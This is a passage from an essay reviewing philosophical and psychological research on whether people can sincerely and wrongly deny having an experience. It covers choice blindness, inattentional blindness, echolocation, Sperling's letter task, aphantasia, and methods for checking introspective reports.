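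Of the ten participants who had never mentioned a switch during the task, nine said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture on the screen. One had reacted to the first two switches with remarks such as "Huh? I did not choose that", then explained the choice anyway. By Hirstein's definition this isn't confabulation, because people who confabulate believe what they say. These participants seem to have been playing along. Participants who mentioned only some of the switches often said they thought they had pressed the wrong key.

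A second experiment, with 23 people, used black-and-white photographs of women's faces, like those in earlier studies. Participants mentioned 60% of the switches but later picked out only 29% of those they hadn't mentioned. This seems to favour real blindness, except that unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. Participants later picked out only 53% of the switches they *had* mentioned, and they wrongly picked about 9% of the unswitched pairs. If a switch was equally memorable whether or not they mentioned it, the share of unmentioned switches that they had noticed is roughly:

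(0.29 − 0.09) ÷ (0.53 − 0.09) ≈ 0.45

So people may have noticed a little under half of the switches they let pass, which leaves a good many that they could really have missed. (Saying something aloud probably makes it easier to remember, in which case the true share is higher.)

Grassi and colleagues concede that their findings may not fully apply to experiments that use real photographs and a conjuring trick. People who see the wrong picture on a computer can blame the computer. But someone who has just been handed a photograph by the experimenter has good reason to believe it is the one they picked, so they may conclude, wrongly but fairly sensibly, that they misremember their choice.

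People also notice more switches when they care about the choice. In one earlier study, children choosing between familiar brands of chocolate noticed about 85% of the switches. Choice blindness may therefore be much better evidence that people with weak preferences are easy to persuade than that people don't know what they want.

### Knowing how one chose

It is easier for people to know what they chose than how they chose it. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) tested how well people know how they choose, in five studies with 1,144 people. In three of these, each participant made 100 choices between two homes to rent or between two films. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Participants then rated how much each attribute had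 mattered to them.

To check these ratings, the researchers needed a separate estimate of what had mattered, and they got it from the choices. Suppose that people give each home a value by multiplying each attribute by its importance and adding up the results:

value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here x₁ might be the size of the home and w₁ the weight this person gives to size. The researchers found the weights that best predicted each person's choices and calculated the correlation between these nine weights and the nine the person reported. A correlation of 1 would mean the reported weights rose and fell exactly in step with the estimated ones, and a correlation of 0 would mean the two had no linear relationship.

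The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, so they could score close to 1 just by naming it. Without people who relied on a single attribute, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. Specialists expected a lower correlation for homes, with 147 decision scientists and others in the field predicting 0.44 on average.

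Participants were worse at describing the method they had used to combine the attributes. Many people simplify the calculation, for instance by giving equal weight to everything they care about, or by noting only which home is better on each attribute. Participants identified the whole method correctly 35%, 36% and 47% of the time in the three studies. Random guessing among the six possible methods would be right 17% of the time.

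People could have given accurate reports without introspection, by looking back over their choices and inferring what they cared about, which is roughly what Nisbett and Wilson think we do. To test this, the last two studies included strangers who saw each person's choices and earned more money the more accurately they worked out the weights. The strangers did fairly well, but their correlations were lower than the choosers' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so people knew something about how they chose that strangers didn't get from seeing the choices.

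This might be introspection, or it might be ordinary self-knowledge, such as knowing that one has always hated small flats. Morris and colleagues doubt the second explanation, because people with more experience of these kinds of choice were no more accurate, but they accept that they haven't ruled it out.

These findings are consistent with the stocking experiment because the two concern different influences. The people choosing homes reported how they had used information in a table, and the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The shoppers were unaware of an influence they had no reason to consider. Morris and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using a subtle visual cue to shift people's choices and then asking them how their choices changed. For now, it seems reasonable to trust people about the considerations they deliberately weighed,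 and to trust them much less about anything else that affected them.

Individuals' accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. How reflective or insightful people rated themselves on questionnaires didn't predict how accurate they would be.

### Missing something in plain view

People overlook the causes of their choices partly because a cause needn't feel like anything. An experience always feels like something, so we might expect people to know their experiences better. The best-known apparent counterexample is a film in which people pass a basketball while a woman in a gorilla suit walks through the scene. About half of viewers who are counting the passes don't notice her.

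The case matters for the reliability of denials only if some of these viewers did see the gorilla, at least faintly. Researchers have usually assumed that viewers who said they hadn't noticed anything didn't see it.

*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, by Makaela Nartker, Ian Phillips and colleagues, tests this assumption on about 25,000 people. In the first of its five experiments, the researchers analysed answers from 374 people who had judged which arm of a cross was longer. The cross appeared for a fifth of a second. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared with it, near the left or right edge of the display. The researchers then asked whether people had noticed anything unusual, and 107 (28.6%) said no. Everyone was then told that there had been a red line and asked which side it was on. Of the 107 who had said no, 68 (63.6%) chose the correct side, compared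 with the 50% expected from guessing.

The effect is small but appeared in more than one task. In the second experiment, 58.5% of the people who hadn't noticed a line correctly said whether it was red or blue. In the last two experiments, a shape crossed the screen for five seconds while people counted how often moving squares bounced off the edges. As a group, those who denied noticing the shape did better than chance on its colour and form, but not on which side of the screen it had been on. In the fifth experiment, their d′ for form was only 0.23, equivalent to about 55% correct for someone who favours neither answer.

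Caution explains some of these denials. The bias towards answering no in the fifth experiment comes from a hit rate of 0.71 and a false-alarm rate of 0.073 (after a standard statistical correction). Since z(0.71) is 0.55 and z(0.073) is −1.45:

c = −½(0.55 − 1.45) = 0.45

If a shape was equally likely to appear or not, a "no" from this group would lower the probability of a shape from 0.5 to about 0.24. The group in the fourth experiment was even more cautious, with a c of 0.85, and a "no" from them would lower the probability only to about 0.38.

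In comments published with the article, reviewers point to an important gap. The 63.6% is a group figure, and different mixes of individuals could produce it. All 107 people might have seen the line faintly. Or, as one reviewer calculates, 29 might have seen it well enough to locate it, while the other 78 saw nothing and half of them guessed correctly. In that case, the usual question would exaggerate the rate of inattentional blindness, but only from 21% to 29%.

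Neither reading proves that any particular person was aware of the line. The other reviewer suggests that people may have experienced nothing and guessed correctly because the line affected them unconsciously. The reviewer also objects that many earlier studies didn't rely on a single yes-no question. In one, the edges of a scene turned black and white, and the researchers asked several increasingly specific questions before showing people the scene again. People who still say they missed the change are probably not just being cautious.

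In reply, Nartker and colleagues say they think awareness comes in degrees, so we should ask how sensitive people were to the line rather than whether they saw it. They also argue that we should treat healthy people's deliberate judgements about an object as evidence that they consciously perceived it, unless there is a compelling reason not to. Phillips relies on a similar principle in the dispute over blindsight. But Nartker and colleagues call this part of their interpretation tentative, and someone who believes in unconscious perception has no reason to accept the principle.

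In the third experiment, 204 people who denied noticing the line were "highly confident" that they had seen nothing unusual, yet as a group they located it slightly better than chance. This would be the most striking evidence of false denials, but it may depend on 18 of them who also said they were highly confident about which side the line was on. The first reviewer thinks these 18 misread the questions or answered by mistake, and that the effect would probably disappear without them. Fourteen of the 18 were right about the side, which fits that suspicion, because someone who had plainly seen the line and clicked "no" by accident could easily say where it was.

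People may also see the line and forget it before anyone asks, since they first had to answer a question about the cross. Their "no" would then be a failure of memory, like the denials of patients who signalled pain during surgery. As a group, these people retained something about the line, so forgetting can't be the whole explanation. But the possibility of forgetting makes it harder to say what any one of them experienced when the line appeared.

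The experiments make it likely that some people who say no to the standard question saw something. They don't show that anyone experienced the line and sincerely denied experiencing it, because the researchers asked only whether people had noticed anything unusual.

### Two answers about one light

A better test would be to ask people about an experience in more than one way at once. Peels, in *The empirical case against introspection* (2016), discusses experiments of this kind by Anthony Marcel, who also questioned stroke patients about their paralysis. Marcel asked people, some of them with healthy brains, to signal whenever they felt that a light had come on, which they could do by blinking, pressing a button or saying yes. People often signalled yes with their eyes and no with their hand on the same trial.

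When Marcel told participants just to guess, their signals didn't conflict in this way. Clumsiness is therefore an unlikely cause of the conflict, since pressing a button is no harder when reporting an experience than when guessing.

Peels replies, fairly, that the change in the light was brief or slight, so the experiment shows little about introspection in ordinary conditions. Peels also replies that the way people answer may affect what they experience. Someone ready to blink, for example, might be more sensitive to light than someone ready to speak. This could explain why people do better on some trials than on others, but not how one person can answer yes and no about the same light. If a single person gave both answers to the same question, one of them was wrong, although it may have been the yes. Marcel himself took the conflict as a reason to doubt that a single subject gave both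 answers.

### Schwitzgebel's case against introspection

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks people make much larger errors than this about what they are experiencing. *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, written for a symposium on his book *Perplexities of Consciousness*, summarises his thesis that we are prone to ignorance and error about our own conscious experience.

Some of his examples involve people claiming too much rather than denying an experience. Many people believe they see a wide area in sharp detail all at once. When they keep their eyes still and attend to things a few degrees from the centre of their gaze, most of them conclude that they were wrong. Peels answers that the whole scene does seem detailed to them, because their eyes keep moving and they remember what they have just seen.

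His example of dreams does involve a denial. In surveys from the 1930s to the 1950s, when most films were black and white, only 9–41% of people said they dreamed in colour. From the 1960s onwards the figures were much higher. Schwitzgebel doubts that dreams changed that much, so he concludes that many people in one of the two periods were wrong. If the later reports are accurate, most people in the earlier period wrongly denied dreaming in colour.

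Peels points out that people filled in these questionnaires long after waking, so they were relying on memory. Dreams are also vague and easy to forget. This seems a good answer, because a person who has forgotten the colours of a dream may well assume that it looked like a film.

Reports of mental imagery are harder to dismiss as a matter of memory. In the nineteenth century, Francis Galton asked people to picture their breakfast table, and several, especially scientists, said they couldn't. Schwitzgebel argues that if these differences were real, people who report vivid images should do better at tasks such as rotating a figure in the mind. By his count, 21 studies found no such relationship, 10 found one and 13 had mixed results. But people can't compare their images with anyone else's, so two people with the same image may describe it differently. As Peels says, it also isn't clear why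 a brighter image would be easier to rotate, so the scientists may have been right that they couldn't picture the table.

### Echolocation

Schwitzgebel's most detailed example is echolocation. People can locate silent objects by the way sounds reflect off them, as bats do, though much less well. Peels describes an experiment in which 26 blindfolded students with normal sight listened for a wall between 0.9 and 3.7 metres away. The experimenters then removed the wall and asked the students to walk to where it had been. Where they stopped showed that they could tell the distances apart. Yet most people, when first asked, say that they can't do this and have no experience of it.

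Some blind people who were very good at detecting obstacles misunderstood how they did it. They thought they felt obstacles as pressure on the face, and researchers called this ability "facial vision". In the 1940s and 1950s, Karl Dallenbach and his students showed that these people depended on echoes. Some participants accepted this only after many trials in which they could hear and many in which they could not.

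Schwitzgebel and Gordon (2000), in *How Well Do We Know Our Own Conscious Experience?*, conclude that people are often grossly mistaken about their experience of echolocation. *Introspection, Anton’s Syndrome, and Human Echolocation*, by Allen-Hermanson, sets out their argument in steps:

1. People echolocate under normal conditions.
2. There is something it is like to echolocate.
3. Under normal conditions, people are often grossly mistaken about this, because they don't realise they are echolocating.
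4. If people can be that mistaken about their experience under normal conditions, introspection of current experience is unreliable.
5. So introspection of current experience is unreliable.

Allen-Hermanson mainly attacks the second step. He agrees that people sometimes experience echoes, but thinks they often use echoes unconsciously. People who echolocate respond to delays between a sound and its echo that are at least fifty times shorter than any they can consciously detect. The auditory system also tends to merge an echo with the original sound, so people hear a footstep and its reflection as one footstep. Someone may therefore truthfully say "I don't hear any echo" while using the echo to avoid a wall.

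Some people say they experience echolocation and others deny it, so Schwitzgebel and Gordon argue that one group must be wrong. They anticipate the reply that the two groups are describing different experiences, since one person may hear echoes near the limit of human hearing and another may not.

Allen-Hermanson adds that it would be odd to believe in experiences that nobody is inclined to report, since we mostly learn what other people experience from what they tell us. This won't persuade anyone who already doubts such reports. But it seems fair to ask Schwitzgebel and Gordon for evidence that the experience was there all along. That people change their minds after practice is weak evidence for this, because the practice may have given them the experience.

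The supposed pressure on the face is a better example of an error, though of a different kind. If the blind participants felt no pressure, they were claiming an experience they didn't have. Allen-Hermanson suggests that some of them did feel something, because people tense their faces when they expect to walk into a wall. He admits that this doesn't fit all the evidence. One participant stopped believing in facial vision only after wearing a veil that kept out air currents, although a veil shouldn't make anyone less afraid of a collision. He also suspects that the early researchers confused participants by not distinguishing questions about how they detected obstacles from questions about what they felt.

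Peels concentrates on the denials, and argues that someone who says "I can't echolocate" is describing an ability, which people don't learn about by introspection. He also argues that most people walking along a corridor never consider whether they are having an experience of echolocation, so they may overlook one without forming the false belief that they lack it. This is true of people in corridors, but someone who denies the experience when a researcher asks does form a belief, which is false if the experience is there.

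His other reply is stronger. People deny that they use sounds to locate a wall, but nobody denies hearing the sounds. If echolocating involves no experience beyond hearing them, then people know what they are hearing but not how they are using it. The blind participants who believed in facial vision would then have made a mistake similar to the shoppers'. They knew an obstacle was in front of them but were wrong about how they knew.

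### Causes, experiences and reluctance

The shoppers were wrong about why they preferred certain stockings, but that gives us no reason to distrust a person who says "I felt nothing". People could be very bad at identifying causes without ever overlooking an experience, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how often people deny experiences that they have.

Some people are reluctant to report what they saw, so a researcher who takes every cautious "no" at face value will miss some experiences. But these people may still know what they saw, and researchers can often find out by asking more directly or by making it easier to say yes. Most of Grassi's participants described the switched photographs when someone asked them directly.

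People who are wrong about their own experience would still be wrong when asked a better question. To establish such an error, researchers would need healthy people who have an experience, understand the question, have no reason to hold back and still sincerely deny having it. Marcel's volunteers, who blinked yes while their hands signalled no, come closest, but they were judging a light that was hard to see.

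## Can science detect an experience that its owner denies?

If a sincere denial guaranteed that the experience was absent, nobody could ever find a mistaken denial. Some leading theories of consciousness come close to implying that guarantee.

According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the person also represents themselves as being in it. In the philosopher David Rosenthal's version, the person must have a thought about the state, such as the thought that they are seeing red. Without that thought, the brain may still process the colour, but there is nothing it is like for the person to see it. Shiller's *Hidden Qualia* lists Rosenthal and Peter Carruthers among those who deny that the character of an experience is independent of the person's beliefs about it. One reason for this view, given in the blog post *Cognitive Access* (2011), is that if there is something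 it is like *for the subject* to have an experience, the subject must presumably have some kind of access to it.

Global workspace theory holds that information is conscious when it becomes available across the brain, to memory, attention, decision-making and speech. Dennett, in *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, compares this to fame. Fame consists in being known to many people, and he thinks consciousness likewise consists in wide availability in the brain, rather than being something that availability causes.

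A denial can still be false under either theory, because people can forget an experience, choose the wrong word for it or answer too cautiously. Rosenthal also allows that the thought that makes a state conscious may itself be unconscious, so a person could have that thought and still reach a different conclusion when asked. Both theories do rule out an experience that is completely cut off from what the person can think, say or do.

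### The isolated colour area

Cohen and Dennett, in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function* (2011), argue that science couldn't study an experience that its owner denies, even if it existed. They imagine surgeons who disconnect the colour areas of a patient's brain from the areas responsible for thought and speech. The colour areas keep working exactly as before, and the rest of the patient's vision is unaffected.

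The surgeons then show the patient a red apple. The patient recognises the apple but can't name its colour. The patient knows that the colour areas are active, and that some scientists take this to mean the patient is experiencing red, but says, "I'm just not having any experience of color whatsoever." The patient doesn't notice any indirect effects either. If that shade of red used to make the patient tense, it no longer does, because becoming tense would be a form of access to the colour.

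Some theories imply that this patient is experiencing red. Victor Lamme, for example, holds that a visual experience arises when visual areas send signals back and forth among themselves, whether or not the rest of the brain can use the result. Cohen and Dennett argue that if a patient who meets every test for lacking the experience can't show such a theory to be false, nothing can, and that theories of this kind are therefore not scientific.

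Cohen and Dennett also consider connecting the colour area to a loudspeaker. This would achieve nothing, because the area can't choose a thought or put it into words. If the surgeons connected it to a system that could do these things, the system would probably report seeing red. But Cohen and Dennett say this would be because the colour information had now reached the functions that consciousness requires, not because the area had been conscious all along.

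Cohen and Dennett are right that the patient's words can't confirm Lamme's theory, but their thought experiment doesn't confirm their own theory either. When an ordinary person reports seeing red, the colour areas are active and the rest of the brain also has access to the result, so we can't learn from ordinary reports which of the two is enough for experience. The imagined surgery separates them, but it also removes the only means of reporting that could have settled the matter. Cohen and Dennett can still say that their theory is simpler, since it doesn't require an extra kind of consciousness that nobody notices. That is a reason to prefer it, but it doesn't show that the patient's colour areas produce no experience.

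A paralysed patient doesn't pose this problem for them. They accept that someone who can't move even an eyelid may be fully conscious, provided the person could act on their experiences if they weren't paralysed.

### Letters that nobody has time to report

The philosopher Ned Block thinks ordinary vision provides evidence of experience without access. In *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* (2011), he relies on an experiment George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling briefly showed people three rows of four letters. They thought they had seen all or nearly all of the letters but could name only three or four. Sperling then repeated the test, but played a tone just after the letters vanished to tell people which row to report. They could name three or four letters from whichever row he chose.

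Since people didn't know in advance which row it would be, they must have retained about as much from each:

3 rows × 3.5 letters = 10.5 letters out of 12

Block concludes that people consciously see almost all of the letters in enough detail to identify them, but can get only three or four into the form of memory they need to report them. Any of the letters could have been reported, unlike anything in Cohen and Dennett's colour area. Block compares this to a lottery, which anyone can win but most people must lose.

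Cohen and Dennett accept that the brain retains the letters but think it does so unconsciously. On their view, before the tone people are conscious of the few letters they attend to and have the impression that there are others. The tone then directs attention to one row, and its letters become conscious. In support, they cite a reading experiment in which a computer replaced all the text with Xs except the word the reader was looking at. Readers didn't notice, but they should have if they had been conscious of which letters surrounded that word.

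Sid Kouider and colleagues looked for similar errors in Sperling's task. They included a rotated or mirror-image letter, and people sometimes reported having seen a normal letter in its place. Block replies that the researchers had also lowered the contrast and flashed a pattern after the letters, so people could report only 1.47 letters per row on average, and hardly any of Sperling's effect was left to investigate. Even then, the researchers estimated that illusions caused errors only about 10–15% of the time.

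Block also argues that nobody has independent evidence for such a detailed unconscious memory, and that the idea contradicts what people say they saw. His case depends heavily on the second point, because both sides predict the same scores. Cova, Gaillard and Kammerer, in *Is the phenomenological overflow argument really supported by subjective reports?*, traced the claim about people's reports to a handful of publications and to researchers' anecdotes. They then repeated Sperling's experiment and a similar one with rectangles, and questioned the participants carefully about what they had experienced. The answers varied, and most didn't support Block's interpretation.

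That weakens Block's argument considerably, though it doesn't show that the unreported letters were unconscious. In *Consciousness Science Underdetermined*, Michel lists whether people experience more than they can report as one of the central questions on which the field has reached no consensus.

Even if Block is right, Sperling's participants don't make false denials. They say they saw *more* than they could name, and Block's opponents, not Block, think they are mistaken. A participant who can't name the letters in the bottom row isn't denying having seen them. The experiment may show that people have experiences they don't report, but they could report any one of them if asked the right question at the right moment.

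### Having an experience and noticing it

People may also fail to report an experience because they haven't noticed they are having it. The psychologist Jonathan Schooler distinguishes being conscious from being *meta-conscious*, which means explicitly taking stock of what one is experiencing. People do this only now and then. Scientific American's *Consciousness Goes Deeper Than You Think* illustrates the difference with breathing. Most readers weren't thinking about the air in their nostrils until the article mentioned it, but they may have been feeling it all along.

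Schooler and colleagues asked people to read a text and signal whenever they caught their minds wandering. The researchers also interrupted some of them at intervals to ask whether their minds were wandering at that moment. Those interrupted were often daydreaming, and many of them said they hadn't been aware of it. They had presumably been experiencing the daydream, since they could report having one, but they hadn't noticed that they had stopped reading.

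This is good evidence that people can have an experience without noticing that they are having it. But these people acknowledged the daydream as soon as someone asked, whereas a false denial requires someone to consider the question and get it wrong. Schooler allows for this too, because taking stock of an experience means translating it into another form, and the translation can be inaccurate. He gives the example of a person who shouts that they aren't angry.

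The shouting is a sign of anger, but it doesn't prove that the person feels angry. If they do, they may be too busy arguing to check how they feel, and might answer differently a minute later. Schooler also found that people who described a photographed face in detail were worse at recognising it afterwards. Putting something into words can evidently distort how people think about it, though these people were describing a face they remembered, not denying that they had seen one.

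Another weakness of the breathing example is that attention may produce the sensation rather than reveal one that was already there. A person who says "I wasn't feeling my breath until you mentioned it" could be right. The same problem arises with people who notice echoes only after practice.

The results on daydreaming are compatible with Rosenthal's theory, under which an unconscious thought about a daydream is enough to make the daydream conscious. They are harder to reconcile with a theory that requires people to know explicitly what they are experiencing.

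### Why presence and absence differ

Philosophers who think introspection can be infallible usually mean judgements that an experience is present, as Gertler does with the throbbing of a headache. Chalmers (2003) defends a related view in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*. When someone attends to a patch of red in their visual field and judges that the experience is like *this*, the red is part of the concept they use, much as a cloth sample glued into a catalogue shows its own colour. A different experience would have produced a different concept, so the judgement can't be false.

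Chalmers limits this claim. It doesn't cover "I am in pain" or "I see red", because these apply a concept the person already had, and people can apply an old concept wrongly. For example, someone who expects to be burnt may briefly mistake a cold sensation for a hot one. The claim also doesn't imply that people can know about all their experiences, since some may be too fleeting, or too far in the background, for anyone to attend to them in the right way.

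As on Gertler's account, Chalmers's guarantee doesn't cover judgements that an experience is absent. He thinks the claim that people can't be wrong about absence is "false in general". The philosopher John Pollock had earlier objected that a view like this would leave negative judgements unprotected. Chalmers accepts this but doesn't see it as a reason to give up the guarantee for positive judgements.

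This asymmetry matters less in practice than it might seem to, because patients talk to doctors in ordinary words, and affirmations in ordinary words can be wrong too. The person who mistakes cold for heat would presumably also deny feeling cold, so one misclassification can produce both a false claim and a false denial. However, that denial is about which sensation the person has, not whether they have one at all.

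### How can anyone check a report?

To detect a false denial, researchers would need evidence strong enough to outweigh what the person says. Brain activity and behaviour are the obvious candidates, but researchers learned which kinds of brain activity accompany experience by asking people what they experienced. Mckilliam quotes Morten Overgaard and Kristian Sandberg, who infer that a measure validated in this way "cannot have any higher precision" than the reports.

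The difficulty affects rating scales as well as brain scans. In *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, Michel discusses the Perceptual Awareness Scale, on which people rate how clearly they saw something. He argues that researchers can't interpret the ratings unambiguously unless they first ask how they know what the scale measures.

Michel nevertheless thinks researchers can check reports without already having a perfect measure, because scientists once did this with temperature. The first people to build instruments for detecting heat had no accurate thermometer to compare them with, so they used their own sense of touch, which they knew was often wrong. The instruments agreed with touch in ordinary conditions, and this gave people some reason to trust them.

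They then needed a case where touch was clearly wrong. If you put one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then move both to a bucket of lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second. It can't be both, so touch must be unreliable here, whereas the instrument gives a single reading. The instruments were therefore as reliable as touch in the cases where touch worked, and more reliable in cases like this one.

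Michel starts from two rough principles about consciousness. The first is that the better a person can see something, the more likely they are to see it consciously. He imagines a large picture of a squirrel that appears on a screen for three seconds at a time. How well a person detects the squirrel is obviously a better guide to whether they consciously see it than how fast their fingernails grow, so sensitivity (d′) deserves some trust in easy cases. The second principle is that people can usually tell whether they are conscious of something, which gives researchers a reason to think that d′ is misleading in blindsight.

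Michel argues that a good method of collecting reports should match d′ in easy cases and people's own judgement in cases like blindsight. Such a method would be more accurate than d′ alone, even though both principles have exceptions.

Researchers can also model how a particular distortion would affect people's answers. Stephen Fleming and Raymond Dolan had people judge whether a string of letters was a word, then bet either £5 or 50p that they were right. Bets are a popular substitute for reports of confidence, but people who hate losing may bet low even when they saw the word well. Fleming and Dolan calculated how an ideal gambler and a loss-averse gambler would bet, and the participants behaved like the loss-averse one. Other researchers later developed versions of the task in which nobody could lose money.

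These methods can make reports more accurate, but they don't yet show how to overrule a denial. Michel sides with the blindsight patient, on the principle that people can usually tell whether they are having an experience. But anyone who thinks the patient is an exception will want to know why the principle should apply.

### Mckilliam's objections

Mckilliam agrees with Michel that researchers can detect errors in introspection, but thinks sceptics have two worries that the history of thermometers doesn't answer.

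The *primacy worry* is that a measure can't correct the source it was derived from. We may believe that seeing well goes with conscious seeing only because we have noticed this in ourselves by introspection. In the lukewarm water example, the water feels different to each hand, so we know that touch has gone wrong even without the thermometer. Patients with blindsight consistently deny seeing the target, so their reports contain no such contradiction. We also know that a bucket of water has roughly one temperature, but we don't know that two people have the same experience, or that one person has the same experience twice.

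The *arbitrariness worry* is that even if behaviour can count against a report, researchers may have no principled way to choose between the two. If two equally reliable friends disagree about whether it is raining, and you have no other evidence, it would be arbitrary to believe one over the other. Some conflicts, such as those in Anton syndrome, are easier to settle, but in a disputed case like blindsight, researchers are likely to favour whichever evidence fits the theory they already prefer.

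Mckilliam proposes using inference to the best explanation twice. Researchers begin with people's reports, which they treat as fallible, and look for behaviour and brain activity that regularly accompany them. If the match is too close to be a coincidence, the best explanation is probably that a common process underlies all three. Researchers can then use evidence of that process to judge cases where a report conflicts with the other signs, again asking what best explains all their observations.

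He illustrates this by changing the water example. You put your hand in one bucket and the water feels cold, then in another and it feels much warmer. The thermometer gives the same reading for both. Your sensations don't contradict each other, since the buckets could be at different temperatures. But if the thermometer has matched touch on many other occasions, and nobody can find anything wrong with it now, the best explanation is that your sense of touch was wrong.

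This seems a good answer to the primacy worry. We trust a thermometer because it agrees with a great many judgements of temperature, so we can use it to correct a single one. In the same way, the reports of many people could justify a test that shows that one of them is wrong. The answer to the arbitrariness worry is less complete, because it works only if one explanation turns out to be clearly better than the others.

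### People who report no mental images

Mckilliam applies the method to mental imagery. Most people say that picturing something is a bit like faintly seeing it. People with *aphantasia* say they have no such experience. Researchers usually measure the difference with a questionnaire that asks how vivid various imagined scenes are. People who describe themselves as aphantasic typically score below 20 out of a maximum of 80.

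In older studies, people's reports of vivid imagery bore no clear relation to how well they could rotate a figure in their minds. Newer studies have found effects that match the reports better:

- If one eye sees a green grid and the other a red one, people see the two alternately. Imagining one of the colours beforehand makes people more likely to see it first, but has almost no such effect on those who report no imagery.
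- Frightening stories make most people sweat slightly, which changes how well their skin conducts electricity. People with aphantasia react much less to the stories, although they react normally to frightening pictures.
- Most people's pupils respond to the brightness of an object they are imagining. Those of people with aphantasia don't, although they respond normally to real objects.

Not every result fits. In one study, people with low imagery scores took longer to mentally rotate a figure the further they had to turn it, as other people do. They may have used a strategy that didn't involve images, as many people with aphantasia say they do. The study also included people with scores of up to about 32, some of whom may have had weak imagery rather than none.

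Someone who says they have no mental images but shows all three of the usual effects might be wrong about their own experience. Or they might be right, because the effects come from unconscious imagery. The philosopher Bence Nanay argues for this second possibility, citing an experiment in which trying *not* to imagine a red apple still made people more likely to see the red grid first. This is suggestive, but trying not to picture something is well known to make people picture it, so some of them may have had a conscious image.

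Mckilliam points out that the two explanations make different predictions about other people. If unconscious imagery explains the case, then besides people who have conscious images and people who have none, there should be a third group who show the physical effects without experiencing images. This group should differ from the other two in how their brains work or how they think. If researchers searched thoroughly and found no such group, the best explanation would be that the person was having images and wrongly denying it. If they did find one, they could check whether the person resembled its members or people with conscious imagery. They should also overrule the denial if the person resembled people with conscious imagery.

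Some invented figures show how much depends on whether some people have only unconscious imagery. Suppose that 90% of people have conscious images and 5% of them wrongly deny it, while 95% of people without conscious images deny having them. Suppose also that all three tests come out positive for 80% of people with imagery, whether conscious or unconscious, but for only 1% of people with none.

Before any tests, a denial lowers the probability of conscious imagery from 0.9 to about 0.32. If unconscious imagery doesn't exist, three positive results raise it again:

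(0.9 × 0.05 × 0.8) ÷ [(0.9 × 0.05 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.95 × 0.01)] ≈ 0.97

That would be a strong reason to overrule the denial. But if 5% of people have only unconscious imagery and another 5% have none, the same results raise the probability only to about 0.48. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because they can't distinguish conscious from unconscious imagery.

The conclusion also depends on how often people wrongly deny having images. If only one in a thousand people with conscious imagery denied it, the probability that a person who denied imagery had it consciously would be about 0.43 after three positive tests, even if nobody had unconscious imagery. The tests would be slightly more likely to have given the wrong result. Repeating them might fix that, but researchers would still need to estimate the rate of false denials, which is itself in dispute.

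### What a sceptic could still say

No one has yet carried out this search for a third group, and Mckilliam says the evidence so far can't settle whether the group exists. If researchers looked and found nothing, a sceptic could reply that conscious and unconscious imagery may differ in some way that present methods can't detect. That reply would be weak if researchers could detect similar differences elsewhere, such as between conscious and unconscious seeing. But people who doubt that unconscious seeing exists will not accept that comparison.

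A more serious objection is that the physical effects may not depend on experience at all. Perhaps the brain produces a stronger signal in people who report vivid images, and that signal affects their pupils and skin whether or not it also produces an experience. The effects would then match most people's reports without being a reliable guide to the exceptional case. In *Is Signal Strength a Confound in Consciousness Research?*, Schwitzgebel rejects one of the central claims of a related paper by Michel, but agrees that researchers rely on doubtful assumptions when they look for the correlates of consciousness. Some argue, for example, that because a certain kind of learning goes with consciousness in humans, any animal capable of it must be conscious. Applying an imagery test to a person who denies having imagery extends a correlation in much the same way.

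Mckilliam can answer that people trust every instrument beyond the cases where they have checked it. A thermometer is useful only because people trust it where they haven't checked it against touch. He doesn't promise certainty, and it would be unreasonable to demand it here and nowhere else in science. If a person showed every known sign of conscious imagery and no sign of anything different, a sceptic who still accepted the denial would have to explain why this person's brain does the same things as everyone else's without the experience.

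But the method requires many people who have the experience and say so. Imagery meets this condition, because most people report it. If everybody failed to report some kind of experience, researchers would have no way to learn which signs go with it.

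## Does a person's denial rule out experience in parts of the brain that speech cannot reach?

People say they feel nothing in their cerebellum, a large structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement, but this may not mean that nothing is felt there. Researchers who study animals often make similar inferences from what people say they don't feel. In *What Do Unconscious Processes in Humans Tell Us About Sentience?*, Waldhorn (2019) looked for abilities that can work unconsciously in people, such as jerking a hand away from a hot stove, because those abilities are poor evidence that an animal is conscious. Waldhorn accepts that most findings about which human processes are conscious depend on what people say about their inner states.

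Whether a denial rules out experience also matters for theories of consciousness. Muehlhauser (2017), in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, points out that simple theories of consciousness apply to a lot of brain activity that seems unconscious, such as the activity behind correct guesses in blindsight. This is the basic argument that consciousness requires something more complex. The argument is much weaker if some of that activity involves experiences that people can't report.

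A person who says "I feel nothing from my cerebellum, so nothing is felt there" could be wrong in two ways. They might be having an experience that they can't detect, in which case their denial is false. Or the experience might belong to the cerebellum and not to the person. Their denial would then be true, but it wouldn't show that the cerebellum feels nothing, just as a driver's lack of toothache doesn't show that the passenger has none.

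Shiller discusses a person's own hidden experiences, which contribute to what it is like to be that person and needn't be faint. In *Do Brains Contain Many Conscious Subsystems?*, Fischer, Shriver and St. Jules discuss conscious states in parts of the brain that the speaking subject cannot access. They assume for the sake of argument that such states belong to separate subjects, but note that this is controversial.

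### Shiller's assumptions

Shiller assumes that a mental state is conscious if and only if it has a phenomenal character, a quality such as the redness of a tomato or the painfulness of a stubbed toe. He also assumes that this quality neither consists in nor depends on what the person believes about it.

Both assumptions are controversial. Someone who follows Michael Graziano and Daniel Dennett might reject the first, saying that the brain uses an oversimplified model of itself and that nothing in reality matches the special qualities this model attributes to our experiences. Higher-order theorists such as Rosenthal reject the second. Muehlhauser largely shares Graziano and Dennett's view but still finds the idea of hidden experiences coherent and at least plausible.

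### Are hidden experiences possible?

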